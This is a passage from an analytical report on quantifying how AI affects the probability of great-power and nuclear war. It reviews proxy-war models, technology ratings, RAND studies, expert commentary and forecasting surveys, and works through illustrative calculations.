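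Kempkey and colleagues never put values into Model A. The values below are illustrative, with AI assumed to make each factor worse by a fifth.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant smaller conflicts per year | 2 | 2.4 |
| Great powers back opposing sides | 25% | 30% |
| They come into direct confrontation | 10% | 12% |
| De-escalation fails | 4% | 4.8% |
| Great-power wars per year | 0.0020 | 0.0041 |

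Four increases of a fifth, multiplied together, roughly double the risk, because 1.2 to the fourth power is 2.07. The probability of a great-power war within ten years rises from 2.0 to 4.1 percent. Each change would be hard to notice. For example, diplomats who used to defuse 96 percent of confrontations would now defuse 95.2 percent, which raises their failure rate from 4 to 4.8 percent.

If AI improves some of the factors, those gains can partly or fully offset the harm from the others. If better crisis-management tools made de-escalation fail a fifth less often, and the other three factors still got worse, the risk would rise by 38 percent instead of 107. If direct confrontations also became a fifth less common, the risk would be 8 percent lower than without AI.

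Historical research offers some values for the inputs, but they vary widely. Kempkey and colleagues cite studies in which states honoured 23 to 30 percent of all their alliance obligations, but about 75 percent of specific military commitments. Using 75 percent for involvement would triple the baseline in the table. Kempkey and colleagues also cite a study of 58 cases in which a great power had promised to defend an ally, and the promise failed to stop the adversary from escalating in 41.4 percent of them. Using that figure for escalation would quadruple the baseline, and making both changes would multiply it by about 12. These figures don't quite match the inputs, because honouring an alliance is different from arming one side in a civil war, and an attack on an ally doesn't necessarily lead to a fight between great powers.

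Because these changes would scale both columns equally, they would alter the number of percentage points that AI adds but not the estimate that AI doubles the risk.

### What the Cold War record can rule out

Kempkey and colleagues call the Cold War a strong counterargument to the proxy pathway, because the superpowers backed opposing sides in dozens of conflicts and none led to a direct war between them. (American and Chinese troops did fight each other in Korea, so whether the count is zero depends on which states qualify as great powers.) They answer that the pressure to escalate was high and that the superpowers managed it well, though sometimes only barely. The superpowers had hours to make decisions, reliable communication with each other, some distance from their proxies, and a shared sense of which actions might lead to nuclear war. AI could weaken several of these protections.

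Some of the evidence that the pressure was high is not very convincing. Kempkey and colleagues mention 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American warning systems between 1977 and 1984, but Barrett and colleagues' counts show that very few such alarms went any further. In any case, false alarms are poor evidence of how often proxy wars brought the superpowers close to fighting, and the failed promises to allies are more relevant.

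But the fact that no proxy war has become a superpower war is weak evidence for the sceptics too. If there were 36 proxy wars, to take an illustrative number, this record would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a risk above about 8 percent per war. The table's baseline implies a risk of 0.4 percent per war (10 percent times 4 percent), which would give an 87 percent chance of no superpower war in all 36. The true risk could be twenty times the baseline, or practically zero, and still be consistent with the record.

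We also cannot tell from the record why the risk was low, and AI's effect depends heavily on the reason. In both of the illustrative accounts of the Cold War below, the risk is 0.4 percent per proxy war.

| | Confrontations common, restraint excellent | Confrontations rare, restraint poor |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy war leads to confrontation | 40% | 0.8% |
| De-escalation fails | 1% | 50% |
| Risk per proxy war | 0.4% | 0.4% |
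| Risk if de-escalation fails two points more often | 1.2% | 0.42% |

If AI makes de-escalation fail two percentage points more often, the risk triples on the first account and hardly changes on the second. Kempkey and colleagues believe something close to the first account, so they worry about anything that interferes with diplomacy. Someone who thinks the superpowers rarely came near a direct clash has much less reason to worry, even if they agree about what AI does to diplomacy. Historians could help settle this by counting how many proxy wars led to a confrontation between the superpowers.

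### From great-power war to nuclear war

Both models end with a great-power war, which might stay conventional. To get the probability of nuclear war, the analyst has to multiply by the chance that such a war turns nuclear. If that chance were one in ten, AI would raise the hazard of nuclear war in the worked example from 0.02 to 0.04 percent a year. AI could change this chance as well. If it also rose by a fifth, the overall multiplier would increase from 2.07 to 2.49.

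Even with this extra factor, the models would leave out some nuclear wars. One is a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan that no great power joins, because Kempkey and colleagues treat fighting between the two countries as a smaller conflict that could draw in the United States and China. Another is a peacetime launch on a false alarm. Their result is therefore only part of the total probability, and it excludes some of the more familiar AI dangers.

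An analyst who fitted Models A and B to history and added the results would also count some dangers twice. For example, the Yom Kippur War of 1973 belongs in Model A because it was a smaller war in which the superpowers backed opposing sides. It also caused a crisis between them, so it would appear in the historical data for Model B's crisis rate.

The same thing can happen with AI's effects. Kempkey and colleagues list five drivers that appear in both models: the quality of information, the time available for decisions, how threatened great powers feel, the spread of military capabilities, and the erosion of norms. Fake video, for example, could make a crisis harder to defuse in Model A and increase distrust in Model B. They also leave out interactions between the pathways, such as better-armed proxies raising the stakes for the states that support them. Counting shared drivers twice makes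 the total too high and ignoring interactions makes it too low, but they do not try to estimate which error is larger.

### Putting a number on every step

Searches found no estimate that adds up several AI channels. However, *Autonomous Weapons Escalation Model* (2025), a page on the public Longterm Wiki, gives a number for every step of one pathway, a "flash war" in which autonomous weapons on two sides react to each other faster than people can intervene. The pathway ends in catastrophic escalation, which need not be nuclear.

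The chain starts with an ambiguous incident, such as a sensor fault. In the middle estimate, a weapon system has a 50 percent chance of misreading the incident as a threat and then a 75 percent chance of retaliating. The other side has an 80 percent chance of striking back, and the exchange then has a 65 percent chance of spiraling out of control. Multiplying these gives 19.5 percent per incident, with low and high estimates of 6.3 and 45.4 percent. The formula has no separate factor for human intervention, because the page counts it among the influences on the chances of retaliation and of a spiral. A diagram on the same page shows a separate 10 to 40 percent chance that people halt the engagement, but including that chance in the formula could count human intervention twice.

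Longterm Wiki uses the formula 1 − (1 − h)^T for annual risk, with the risk per incident as h and the number of incidents a year as T. But the annual figures on the page do not follow from the formula.

| Scenario | Incidents per year | Risk per incident | Published annual risk | Annual risk from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive only | 10 | 6.3% | 0.5% | 48% |
| Supervised autonomy | 25 | 19.5% | 4.2% | 99.6% |
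| Competitive deployment | 40 | 19.5% | 6.8% | Over 99.9% |
| Unilateral breakout | 50 | 45.4% | 14.8% | Practically 100% |

The published annual figures would require a risk per incident more than 100 times lower than the one published with them. Longterm Wiki then gives a headline estimate of 1 to 5 percent a year for competitive deployment, explaining that incidents are not independent. Correlation can't explain an estimate that low, because even if all 40 incidents in a year were certain to turn out the same way, the annual risk would still be 19.5 percent. An estimate of 5 percent could make sense if years with that many incidents came only once in two decades, but the calculation doesn't include how often such years occur.

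The page gives no source for the four probabilities, and its editors still list the quantitative analysis and the limitations among the sections to complete, so it is poor evidence about the size of the risk. It does illustrate a general problem with chains of guesses. Probabilities such as 50 or 75 percent look moderate one at a time, but the calculation for a whole year shows that together they make a flash war almost certain. Anyone who finds that unbelievable has to lower at least one of them a great deal.

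### Rating technologies on a scale

Rating a development from low to high is easier than assigning it a probability. Aird and Aldred rated 17 developments this way in *Technological developments that could increase risks from nuclear weapons* (2023). They did most of the work in 2021 and 2022 and describe the ratings as "very quick, rough guesses". The importance rating covers how a development would affect the odds and consequences of nuclear conflict if the development occurred. A separate rating covers how likely or how close the development is. The ratings most relevant to AI follow, with one other development for comparison.

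| Development | Importance | Likelihood or closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Advances in AI capabilities | Medium/High | Medium/High |
| Cyberattack or cyberdefence capabilities | Medium/High | Medium/High |
| Better detection of nuclear launchers and their platforms | Medium/High | Medium/High |
| AI-assisted production or design of nuclear weapons | Medium/High | Medium/Low |
| Advances in autonomous weapons | Medium | Medium/High |
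| More integration of AI with NC3 | Medium | Medium |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | High | Low |

Aird and Aldred rate the threat to retaliatory forces above AI in nuclear command on both measures. They have no separate entries for disinformation or for preventive war over an AI lead.

Turning the ratings into an estimate requires assigning a number to each grade. If the five grades from Low to High count as 1 to 5 points, and we multiply importance by likelihood, AI in NC3 scores 9, detection scores 16, and atomically precise manufacturing (building things atom by atom) scores 5. If instead each grade of importance is three times the one below it, from 1 to 81, and Low, Medium and Medium/High likelihood mean 10, 50 and 70 percent, detection still comes first with 18.9, but atomically precise manufacturing moves above AI in NC3, with 8.1 against 4.5. Both conversions are illustrative,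 and nothing in the ratings favours either one. The ratings support the claim that detection matters more than AI in NC3, since it has the higher grade for both importance and likelihood, but they don't determine how much more.

The scores would also be unsuitable for adding together. Aird and Aldred list detection, autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and AI in NC3 among the ways that advances in AI capabilities could matter, so the first entry in the table overlaps with several others. Importance also includes consequences, so a high rating need not mean that war becomes more likely. For example, Aird and Aldred mention a rough calculation by Carl Shulman in which the United States and China could each build more than 20,000 intercontinental missiles if they spent as large a share of their economies on the military as states did in the 1950s. Rapid economic growth from AI could make that number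 far larger. Such arsenals could make a nuclear war much deadlier, whether or not they made it more likely.

A one-word rating for a whole period also hides changes in risk over time. Aird and Aldred quote a 2018 RAND study whose workshop participants expected the greatest danger just after AI enabled a new capability, when errors and misunderstandings would be common. They thought the danger would later shrink and that AI might eventually make fewer errors than people. An analyst could represent this with a multiplier above 1 for the first few years and below 1 afterwards.

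Some of the ratings are dated, such as the "medium" likelihood of more AI in NC3, which is less useful now that the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes AI's integration into nuclear systems as under way. Others were inconsistent from the start. Aird and Aldred give missile defence medium importance and medium likelihood in their summary, but medium/low importance and medium/high likelihood in the section on it. They also mostly set aside ways the same technologies could reduce nuclear risk, so their ratings describe AI's harmful effects and can't be used as estimates of AI-attributable risk.

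In Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* (2023), Oliver Guest takes four pathways from the existing literature and lists the questions researchers would need to answer to estimate the size of each. He also argues that some of the pathways have a smaller effect than their proponents think. He offered the questions as possible research projects for others because he thought it very unlikely that he would pursue them further himself.

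## Ranking the pathways without adding them up

Many specialists in nuclear strategy identify pathways from AI to war and argue about which matter most, but don't try to calculate a total. There are practical reasons to stop there. A government choosing between a ban on automated launch and limits on hypersonic missiles can work out which would remove more danger without knowing the overall probability of nuclear war. Specialists also tend to know more about how a pathway works than about how often it would end in war.

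### When belief is enough

RAND made an early attempt in May and June 2017, when nuclear and AI specialists met at three workshops, with 16, 19 and 15 participants, to discuss how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes where the participants agreed and disagreed but gives no probabilities.

The first workshop started from possible conflicts, on the premise that geopolitics is easier to predict than AI. In one scenario, Pakistan uses tactical nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian force withdraw. Participants then looked for uses of AI that would appeal to the nuclear states involved. Participants in the second workshop debated whether AI could find and target an enemy's retaliatory forces, and whether it should advise leaders in a crisis. Those in the third, including officials from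 the US Army, the Pentagon and the State Department, considered how to respond.

Participants seemed to agree that advanced AI could seriously undermine nuclear stability, but they disagreed about how and why. Geist and Lohn sort their opinions into three camps. "Complacents" thought the dangerous tasks were too hard even for advanced AI. "Alarmists" thought AI might manage some of them but should have no part in nuclear war. "Subversionists" focused on an enemy's ability to trick the AI, which could help or harm stability. A state could worry less about its missiles if it knew how to fool the software tracking them, but it might risk a first strike if it thought it could fool an enemy's warning system.

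The most important finding for estimating probabilities is that a system for tracking missile launchers "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". A state that fears for its launchers may build more weapons or prepare to fire early, whether or not the enemy could find them. Geist and Lohn add that a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that works. Their example is Russia, which once planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. Worries about American threats to the mobile missiles seem to have changed its leaders' minds. Although the technology for tracking mobile launchers was still far from ready, they invested in a new silo-based missile, the Sarmat, and leaned towards launching during an attack instead of waiting it out.

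An engineering estimate of what AI can do would therefore miss much of the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5 percent chance that AI will be able to find nearly all of a country's launchers within a decade, and a 40 percent chance that the country's leaders will believe it can. An analyst who used the first number would underestimate the chance of this danger by a factor of eight.

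The workshops are weaker evidence about how many experts hold each view. Geist and Lohn note that the AI engineers who came were probably more interested in safety than most of their colleagues, so Complacents may have been underrepresented. Geist and Lohn also set superintelligence aside because they thought it would make nuclear policy irrelevant by either saving or destroying humanity. This leaves out much of what people now fear about a race for the most advanced AI.

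### Six pathways and one verdict

Seven years later, other RAND researchers, Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak, reached a less alarming conclusion in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025). Each of their six pathways to war depends on a condition, and only some of the pathways correspond to the five channels.

| Pathway | What would have to happen | Closest channel |
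|---|---|---|
| Shift in the balance of power | AI gives a state a large advantage, and its leaders see new opportunities for aggression | None |
| Preventive war | Leaders fear that a rival will gain a large advantage and consider attacking to stop it | Preventive war |
| Cheaper aggression | AI greatly reduces the human and material costs of war | None |
| Social upheaval | AI disrupts the economy and society, and leaders turn public anger against a foreign enemy | None |
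| Accidents | AI takes military action that nobody intended | Automated command, in part |
| Distorted decisions | AI tools give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice | Early warning, in part |

They judge each of the six pathways unlikely to trigger a major war directly. They point to nuclear deterrence, leaders' habit of managing crises, and safeguards such as institutions and human oversight.

How reassuring this is depends on whether AI weakens those restraints. Participants in the RAND workshops feared that AI would weaken leaders' belief in retaliation, and automation bias makes human oversight less reliable. A reported incident from spring 2026 is consistent with both the worry and the reassurance. According to *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026), the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel after a chatbot misidentified materials on board, but no war followed.

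The word "directly" also narrows the conclusion. AI might rarely cause a war directly and still make wars more frequent, for example by making ordinary crises harder to settle. Someone could accept all of the four researchers' conclusions and still believe that AI doubles the annual risk of nuclear war.

### Dismissing the machine that launches

In an AI Frontiers commentary, the defence writer Peter W. Singer firmly ranks AI deciding on a nuclear launch last among the pathways. He does not expect any government to allow it. His reasons are partly technical, since an enemy could manipulate the system's inputs and there are no nuclear wars to train it on, but mostly political. He argues that leaders are confident in their own judgment and won't give up the most important decision they could ever face, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power.

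Singer also thinks armed forces have little use for such a system. They want AI for fast campaigns in which they must repeatedly find a moving target, strike it and check the result. Nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners have already chosen. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that China's military published, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. (This is only modest evidence, because a secret programme might not appear in published requests.) Singer therefore considers it unrealistic to worry about simulations in which language models chose nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time.

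Singer thinks AI is making it more likely that people will start a nuclear war, through arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed.

He argues that falling behind is more frightening in AI than in earlier arms races. Germany launched 17 large warships between 1908 and 1912 to Britain's 29, and still had a fleet worth fearing. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700. Leaders seem to believe that a similar gap in AI would leave them helpless, perhaps permanently, so they may treat each advance by a rival as an emergency.

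AI makes miscalculation more likely because it helps states deceive each other and its errors can mislead its users. Rivals also can't count AI capabilities as they count ships or missiles. Singer compares this to the "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. He thinks overconfident people may be a greater danger than faulty software. Before the First World War, leaders mistakenly thought that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, which encouraged them to move quickly.

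Singer's third mechanism concerns hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled navigation and control to manoeuvre around sensors. Defenders detect them later than ordinary intercontinental missiles, though they are not much faster. He says this could cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

In Barrett and colleagues' false-alarm model, cutting decision time from 16 minutes to an illustrative five would raise the chance that a false alarm is still unresolved at the deadline from about 1 percent to 24 percent. Glide weapons would make little difference where leaders already fear a missile from a nearby submarine. An analyst would also have to decide how much of the lost time to attribute to AI. If a glide weapon with older guidance could evade sensors almost as well, most of the effect would belong in the baseline.

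### Confidence in retaliation

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* points out that most of the literature on AI and war concentrates on risks and ethics and pays less attention to the advantages better information might bring in bargaining. A ranking based on that literature could easily have the same imbalance. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, tries to avoid this by giving the arguments on both sides of each pathway. For example, uncrewed nuclear-armed bombers or submarines would have nobody on board to prevent an accident, but they could also stay on patrol for months and make a small nuclear power more confident that it could retaliate.

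Horowitz thinks both sides can be right at different times. When a technology is new, people often expect too much of it. Operators then miss its errors, and leaders may take chances in a crisis because they trust its output too much. He considers this automation-bias period the most dangerous. Later, often after accidents, people may trust the technology less than it deserves. During this "trust gap", staff at a warning centre might ignore software that could have exposed a false alarm. With more experience, expectations come to match performance, and both kinds of mistake become less common. Participants in the RAND workshops also thought the early period was the riskiest, but Horowitz adds a later period when the danger comes from using AI too little.

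The sequence is not inevitable. Horowitz acknowledges that some technologies never go through a period of hype, and that a serious accident can set adoption back. A little too much distrust might be useful in a warning centre because it would protect against automation bias.

He also expects the effect to vary between countries. States that trust their second-strike forces have little reason to risk using unreliable AI, but those that fear losing their forces or leaders in a sudden attack may accept the risk in exchange for speed. This could explain why American officials have been cautious while Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, and suggests that North Korea or Pakistan might find automation tempting.

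On this view, AI could raise the total risk even if it made most nuclear states safer. Suppose AI multiplies the hazard by 0.9 where states are confident in their forces and by 1.5 where they are not. If insecure states account for a tenth of the baseline hazard, the overall multiplier is 0.96 and AI makes nuclear war slightly less likely. If they account for three tenths, it is 1.08. AI raises the total risk once their share exceeds one sixth. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why deciding whether AI raises or lowers the total risk requires knowing where the baseline risk lies.

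Horowitz doubts that AI-driven surveillance will soon make submarines or mobile launchers easy to destroy, but leaders who believe it will may automate their own warning or launch systems in response. The second-strike channel would then increase the danger in two others, and an analyst who ranked each channel separately might rank it too low.

### Where the rankings conflict

Singer and Horowitz disagree most clearly about dictators. Singer argues that authoritarian leaders want personal control and so will never delegate a launch. Horowitz agrees that they want control, but thinks this may lead them to automate, because automation leaves fewer people between the leader and the weapon who could disobey. They may be describing different decisions, since a dictator could insist on giving the order himself and still have machines carry it out. Singer's argument covers only the order, while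 the automated-command channel includes both the order and its execution.

The sources also differ in how much weight they give retaliatory forces. Horowitz treats states' confidence in those forces as the main factor in whether they use AI dangerously, and tracking launchers was one of the two central cases in the RAND workshops. Launcher tracking is not one of Singer's three mechanisms or a separate entry among the six pathways.

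The workshops' other central case was an AI adviser. Participants seemed to split by generation over whether leaders might grow comfortable with one. Singer doubts that leaders would follow a machine's advice against their own judgment, but advice could also do harm by strengthening a mistaken belief that a leader already holds. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, emphasise this kind of danger. They list the amplification of human blind spots, faster escalation and information overload, but not arms racing.

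Opinions differ even more about preventive war. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, sees a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, mainly because rivals would struggle to commit to a bargain. According to Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, such a war should be unlikely, because even a perfect intelligence would find it hard to win easily against a capable enemy. This conclusion depends on policymakers sharing that view of war, so here too leaders' beliefs may matter more than what AI can do. Horowitz does not discuss preventive war, but this doesn't mean he thinks it matters little, because his analysis excludes general-purpose AI of this kind.

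### Can a ranking do without numbers?

A ranking limits the relative sizes of the pathways. If five pathways all add risk and don't overlap, the largest must account for at least a fifth of the total, and the third-largest can't account for more than a third. These limits don't hold if some pathways reduce risk, and they don't show how large the total is.

Deciding which pathways to address first takes more than ranking them by likelihood. Singer would prioritize limits on hypersonic weapons over measures to keep AI out of launch decisions, partly because he finds automated launch so improbable. Suppose, for illustration, that some state has a 2 percent chance of automating its launch decision, and that this would add one percentage point to the annual probability of nuclear war. The expected increase is 0.02 points. If hypersonic weapons, which already exist, add 0.01 points, automated launch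 contributes twice as much despite being unlikely. Singer may well be right about the priorities, but to show it he would need some idea of how dangerous automated launch would be as well as how unlikely it is.

"Probably won't" is also a probability, though a vague one, since it literally means anything below 50 percent. If the six RAND pathways were independent and equally likely, each could have a probability of almost 11 percent before a big war became more likely than not. At 1 percent each, the combined probability would be about 6 percent. Both cases fit the title, but a government would probably respond to them very differently. Vague words can also exaggerate disagreement, since Delaney could call a 10 percent chance of war "significant" and the RAND researchers could call the same chance "unlikely".

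An analyst who prefers not to give numbers can reply that a total would hide how much AI's effect depends on context. Glide weapons could make one kind of false alarm 23 times more likely to be unresolved at the deadline and leave another almost unchanged. A multiplier of 1.08 could combine states that AI makes safer with states it makes more dangerous, and describe neither. A precise total might also suggest knowledge that nobody has, since Horowitz says the evidence is too thin for even a weak empirical claim about AI's effect on nuclear stability.

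This is a good argument against publishing only an average, but a word such as "unlikely" averages over the same differences. An analyst can keep the context by giving a separate multiplier for each situation, but nine nuclear states, three stages of trust and five channels would require 135 multipliers, almost all of them guesses. The analyst could start with the few states and rivalries that account for most of the baseline risk, because even a large error elsewhere would barely change the total.

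## Forecasting the total first

An analyst can also start with the total, by asking people how likely nuclear war is by any route and leaving the channels for later. This forecast covers routes that nobody thought to list, and it avoids counting a danger twice because there are no parts to add. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) argue that computer models, which work for epidemics and the climate, can't readily capture the political and human side of nuclear risk. They see considered human judgment as a possible alternative.

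The evidence for this approach comes largely from forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. One team, the Good Judgment Project, consistently beat its competitors at predicting events such as pandemics and changes of political leadership. Its best participants, known as superforecasters, also outperformed experts and intelligence analysts. On this view, people with such records should estimate the total probability, and channels are mainly useful for explaining or checking their estimate. Williams and colleagues also cite a 2018 study in which geopolitical forecasts became less accurate when researchers converted them into broad ranges, which is a reason to prefer a number to a word such as "unlikely".

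### Two baselines, five times apart

Williams and colleagues ran their survey for the Forecasting Research Institute and Open Nuclear Network. In spring 2024, 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters answered a first questionnaire, and all but three answered a second that summer. The experts needed at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. The median participant spent nine hours on the two questionnaires, with superforecasters taking about 13 hours and experts about seven and a half.

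The main question was how likely it is that, by 2045, nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. A sample of the US public also answered it.

| Group | People | Median forecast | Middle half of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| US public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

A 5 percent probability over 20 years corresponds to a constant annual hazard of about 0.26 percent, and a 1 percent probability to about 0.05 percent. Either could serve as a baseline. Both are far below Hellman's 1 percent a year, though part of that gap may come from the survey's threshold of 10 million deaths.

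The superforecasters' record is a reason to prefer their number, but not a very strong one. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence for forecasting skill comes from questions about the next one to six months, and this question covers two decades. The experts' record is no better established. In a 2005 survey, 79 security specialists gave a median forecast of 20 percent for a nuclear attack within ten years, and none occurred. This counts only slightly against them, because a 20 percent forecast means an attack was unlikely.

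Because nobody can score the forecasts until 2045, Williams and colleagues also asked participants to guess the experts' median forecast. In earlier research, people who were good at this kind of guessing also tended to forecast real events well. Superforecasters guessed the experts' median for a catastrophe better than the experts did. The median forecast was 25 percent among the third of experts who guessed worst and 2 percent among the third who guessed best. This might mean that the most alarmed experts have poor judgment. It could equally mean that someone who puts the risk at 25 percent expects colleagues to be worried too, and so guesses too high. In a second set of guesses, about nearer events such as a nuclear test, the experts who guessed better generally gave higher forecasts of catastrophe instead.

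Also, most of the survey's participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few had direct experience of Russia, China or the Koreas.

Participants then divided the risk among pairs of adversaries by saying which pair would most likely be the main cause if a catastrophe happened. Russia and NATO came first overall, but the experts spread the risk fairly evenly. The medians below are listed separately for experts who chose to answer detailed questions about a pair and those who didn't.

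| Adversaries | Experts who chose this pair | Other experts |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO | 25% | 20% |
| Korean Peninsula | 28% | 20% |
| India and Pakistan | 15% | 15% |
| China and the United States | 15% | 10% |

Participants could also assign risk to Israel and Iran or to other causes. The difference between the two groups of experts was statistically significant only for the Korean Peninsula.

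An analyst needs this kind of division to apply Horowitz's argument that AI is more dangerous when used by states that doubt their retaliatory forces, which may include North Korea and Pakistan. On the lower figures, the Korean Peninsula and the India-Pakistan pair together account for roughly 35 percent of the risk. Applying the illustrative multipliers used earlier, 1.5 in those two places and 0.9 everywhere else, gives an overall multiplier of 1.11. This calculation is too simple because it attributes all the risk in each pair to the less secure state, but it shows how a forecast of the total can supply weights that a study of channels lacks.

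### What the survey asked about AI

None of the questions was about how the total would differ without AI. The closest was about a policy under which the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom would develop a shared framework for assessing the risks of AI in NC3 and agree to a moratorium on high-risk AI models there. The median expert thought this would reduce the risk of a catastrophe by 20 percent, and the median superforecaster by 7 percent. Nobody thought it would increase the risk, and about a fifth of the experts expected no effect.

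Williams and colleagues told participants to count only what the policy would cause and ignore what its adoption would reveal about relations between the five states. Each answer therefore implies a rough multiplier. If the risk with the policy is 0.8 times the risk without it, the risk without it is 1.25 times the risk with it. The superforecasters' answer gives a multiplier of about 1.08.

These multipliers are poor substitutes for an estimate of AI's whole effect. They could be too low because the policy doesn't bind India, Pakistan, North Korea or Israel, and doesn't cover disinformation or preventive war. They could be too high because five rivals who negotiated such an agreement might also understand each other better, which would lower the risk for reasons unrelated to AI. But they do show a problem with using 5 percent or 1 percent as a baseline. Participants were forecasting the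 real future, so their totals already include whatever effect they expected AI to have. If AI raises the risk by a quarter, the experts' 5 percent implies a baseline of 4 percent without AI.

Experts agreed much more closely about the policy's effect than about the total. The middle half of their estimates for the risk with the policy ranged from 0.6 to 0.96 times the risk without it. The top of that range is 1.6 times the bottom, compared with 18.5 times for the probability of a catastrophe. This supports asking people for multipliers, though some of the agreement arises because no policy can remove more than all of the risk. Events that increase risk have no such limit, and estimates of their effects diverged widely. For a deliberate nuclear detonation before 2030, other than a test, the middle half of the multipliers ranged from 1.5 to 31.

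One question relevant to the second-strike channel had participants consider a future in which a panel of experts agreed by 2030 that better tracking had made American, Russian or Chinese missile submarines significantly less reliable for retaliation. The median participant would not change their forecast in that case. This fits badly with Aird and Aldred's ratings, which place the detection of launchers above AI in nuclear command. However, the question left out land-based mobile missiles, and many participants thought submarines mattered but disagreed about whether easier detection would raise or lower the risk.

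The survey also included a question about the kind of mistaken counterattack that Barrett and colleagues model, so it can be used to check the early-warning channel. The median expert gave this a 1.3 percent chance of happening anywhere before 2030, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.1 percent. Barrett and colleagues' median of 0.9 percent a year would imply about 5 percent over the same period, for the United States and Russia alone. Their other version, in which leaders launch only during a crisis, would imply 1.7 percent.

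So the experts' estimate is close to the crisis-only version of the model, while the superforecasters' is far below both versions. The model could still be right, because the forecasters had no better data on false alarms than the modellers did. But an analyst who accepts the superforecasters' total can't also accept an estimate for one channel that is several times larger. The same constraint would apply to a model of AI's effect on false alarms.

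### Twenty orders of magnitude

Governments already act on forecasts of nuclear use. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) recounts the journalist Bob Woodward's report that an American intelligence assessment from autumn 2022 gave a 50 percent chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled its troops in Kherson. Fear of such an attack apparently led to a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow against it.

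To find out how much specialists agree about such numbers, Kwong and colleagues ran a pilot study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. In 2024 they held three one-day workshops on crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia and China. Each workshop had 12 to 14 participants. The 36 people who took part included expert forecasters, nuclear policy specialists, country specialists and a few psychologists.

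Each workshop considered four hypothetical crises set in 2029, in which 25 people had already died. In one of them, the United States and South Korea announce plans to base American nuclear weapons in South Korea. North Korea fires at allied aircraft during an exercise, the allies destroy the missile battery that fired, and North Korea then strikes the air base where the weapons would be based.

Participants estimated how likely the crisis was to climb a ladder with five further steps:

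1. Another 100 people die.
2. The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert.
3. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region, which could include a test or demonstration outside its own territory.
4. The United States uses a nuclear weapon.
5. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon against an American state.

The forecasters had to give a probability for moving from each step to the next, and could also give probabilities for skipping steps. They discussed how escalation might happen but kept their numbers private to avoid influencing each other.

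Their answers differed enormously. Estimates of the probability that one of the crises with China would reach the top step spanned 20 orders of magnitude. Kwong and colleagues illustrate this by imagining that the crisis happened once every second. An all-out nuclear war would then occur after about 11 seconds on average by one participant's estimate, and after more than 2,000 times the current age of the universe by another's. Differences between the very smallest estimates probably mean little, since they all amount to "never", but Kwong and colleagues think a forecast of 1 in 100,000 differs meaningfully from one of 1 in 10 billion.

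The paper also mentions another group whose estimates spanned seven orders of magnitude. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent track records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their estimates ranged from 2 in 10,000 to 5 in 100 billion. A good record evidently doesn't ensure agreement about nuclear war, even over a single month. In the workshops, a participant's field of expertise made no difference to how likely they thought escalation was. These results weaken the case for simply handing the question to good forecasters.

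Kwong and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to deep disagreement about how escalation works, rather than to forecasting as a method. Their clearest evidence is that participants disagreed about the route a crisis would take up the ladder. There are 16 possible routes to the top, depending on which steps a crisis skips. On average, participants' forecasts implied a 70 to 75 percent chance that an all-out war, if it happened, would take the route they each considered most likely. Yet in each crisis, the participants' favourites were spread across five to eight different routes. In one North Korean crisis, one participant was almost certain that an all-out war would come in a single jump from the opening crisis, while another was certain that it would pass through every step.

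This shows that participants expected escalation to happen in very different ways, but it doesn't fully explain why their totals differed. Two people could expect different routes to all-out war and still both put its chance at 1 in 1,000. Kwong and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise was less useful for understanding why participants disagreed about the overall likelihood. They suggest dividing each step into its own set of pathways, which would take far longer than a day.

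The spread also limits what we could learn about AI from a similar exercise. Kwong and colleagues hoped to learn whether crises with North Korea were more dangerous than those with Russia or China, but none of the comparisons came close to statistical significance. If one group estimated the risk from a crisis with AI in the warning system and another estimated it without AI, the variation between participants could easily hide even a tenfold effect. It would be better to have each participant estimate both versions and compare the ratios, because someone who gives very low probabilities would probably do so in both.

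### Two forecasts that mention AI

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the user will_aldred (2024) asked *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. In late October 2025, the forecast was 30 percent, based on 34 forecasters.

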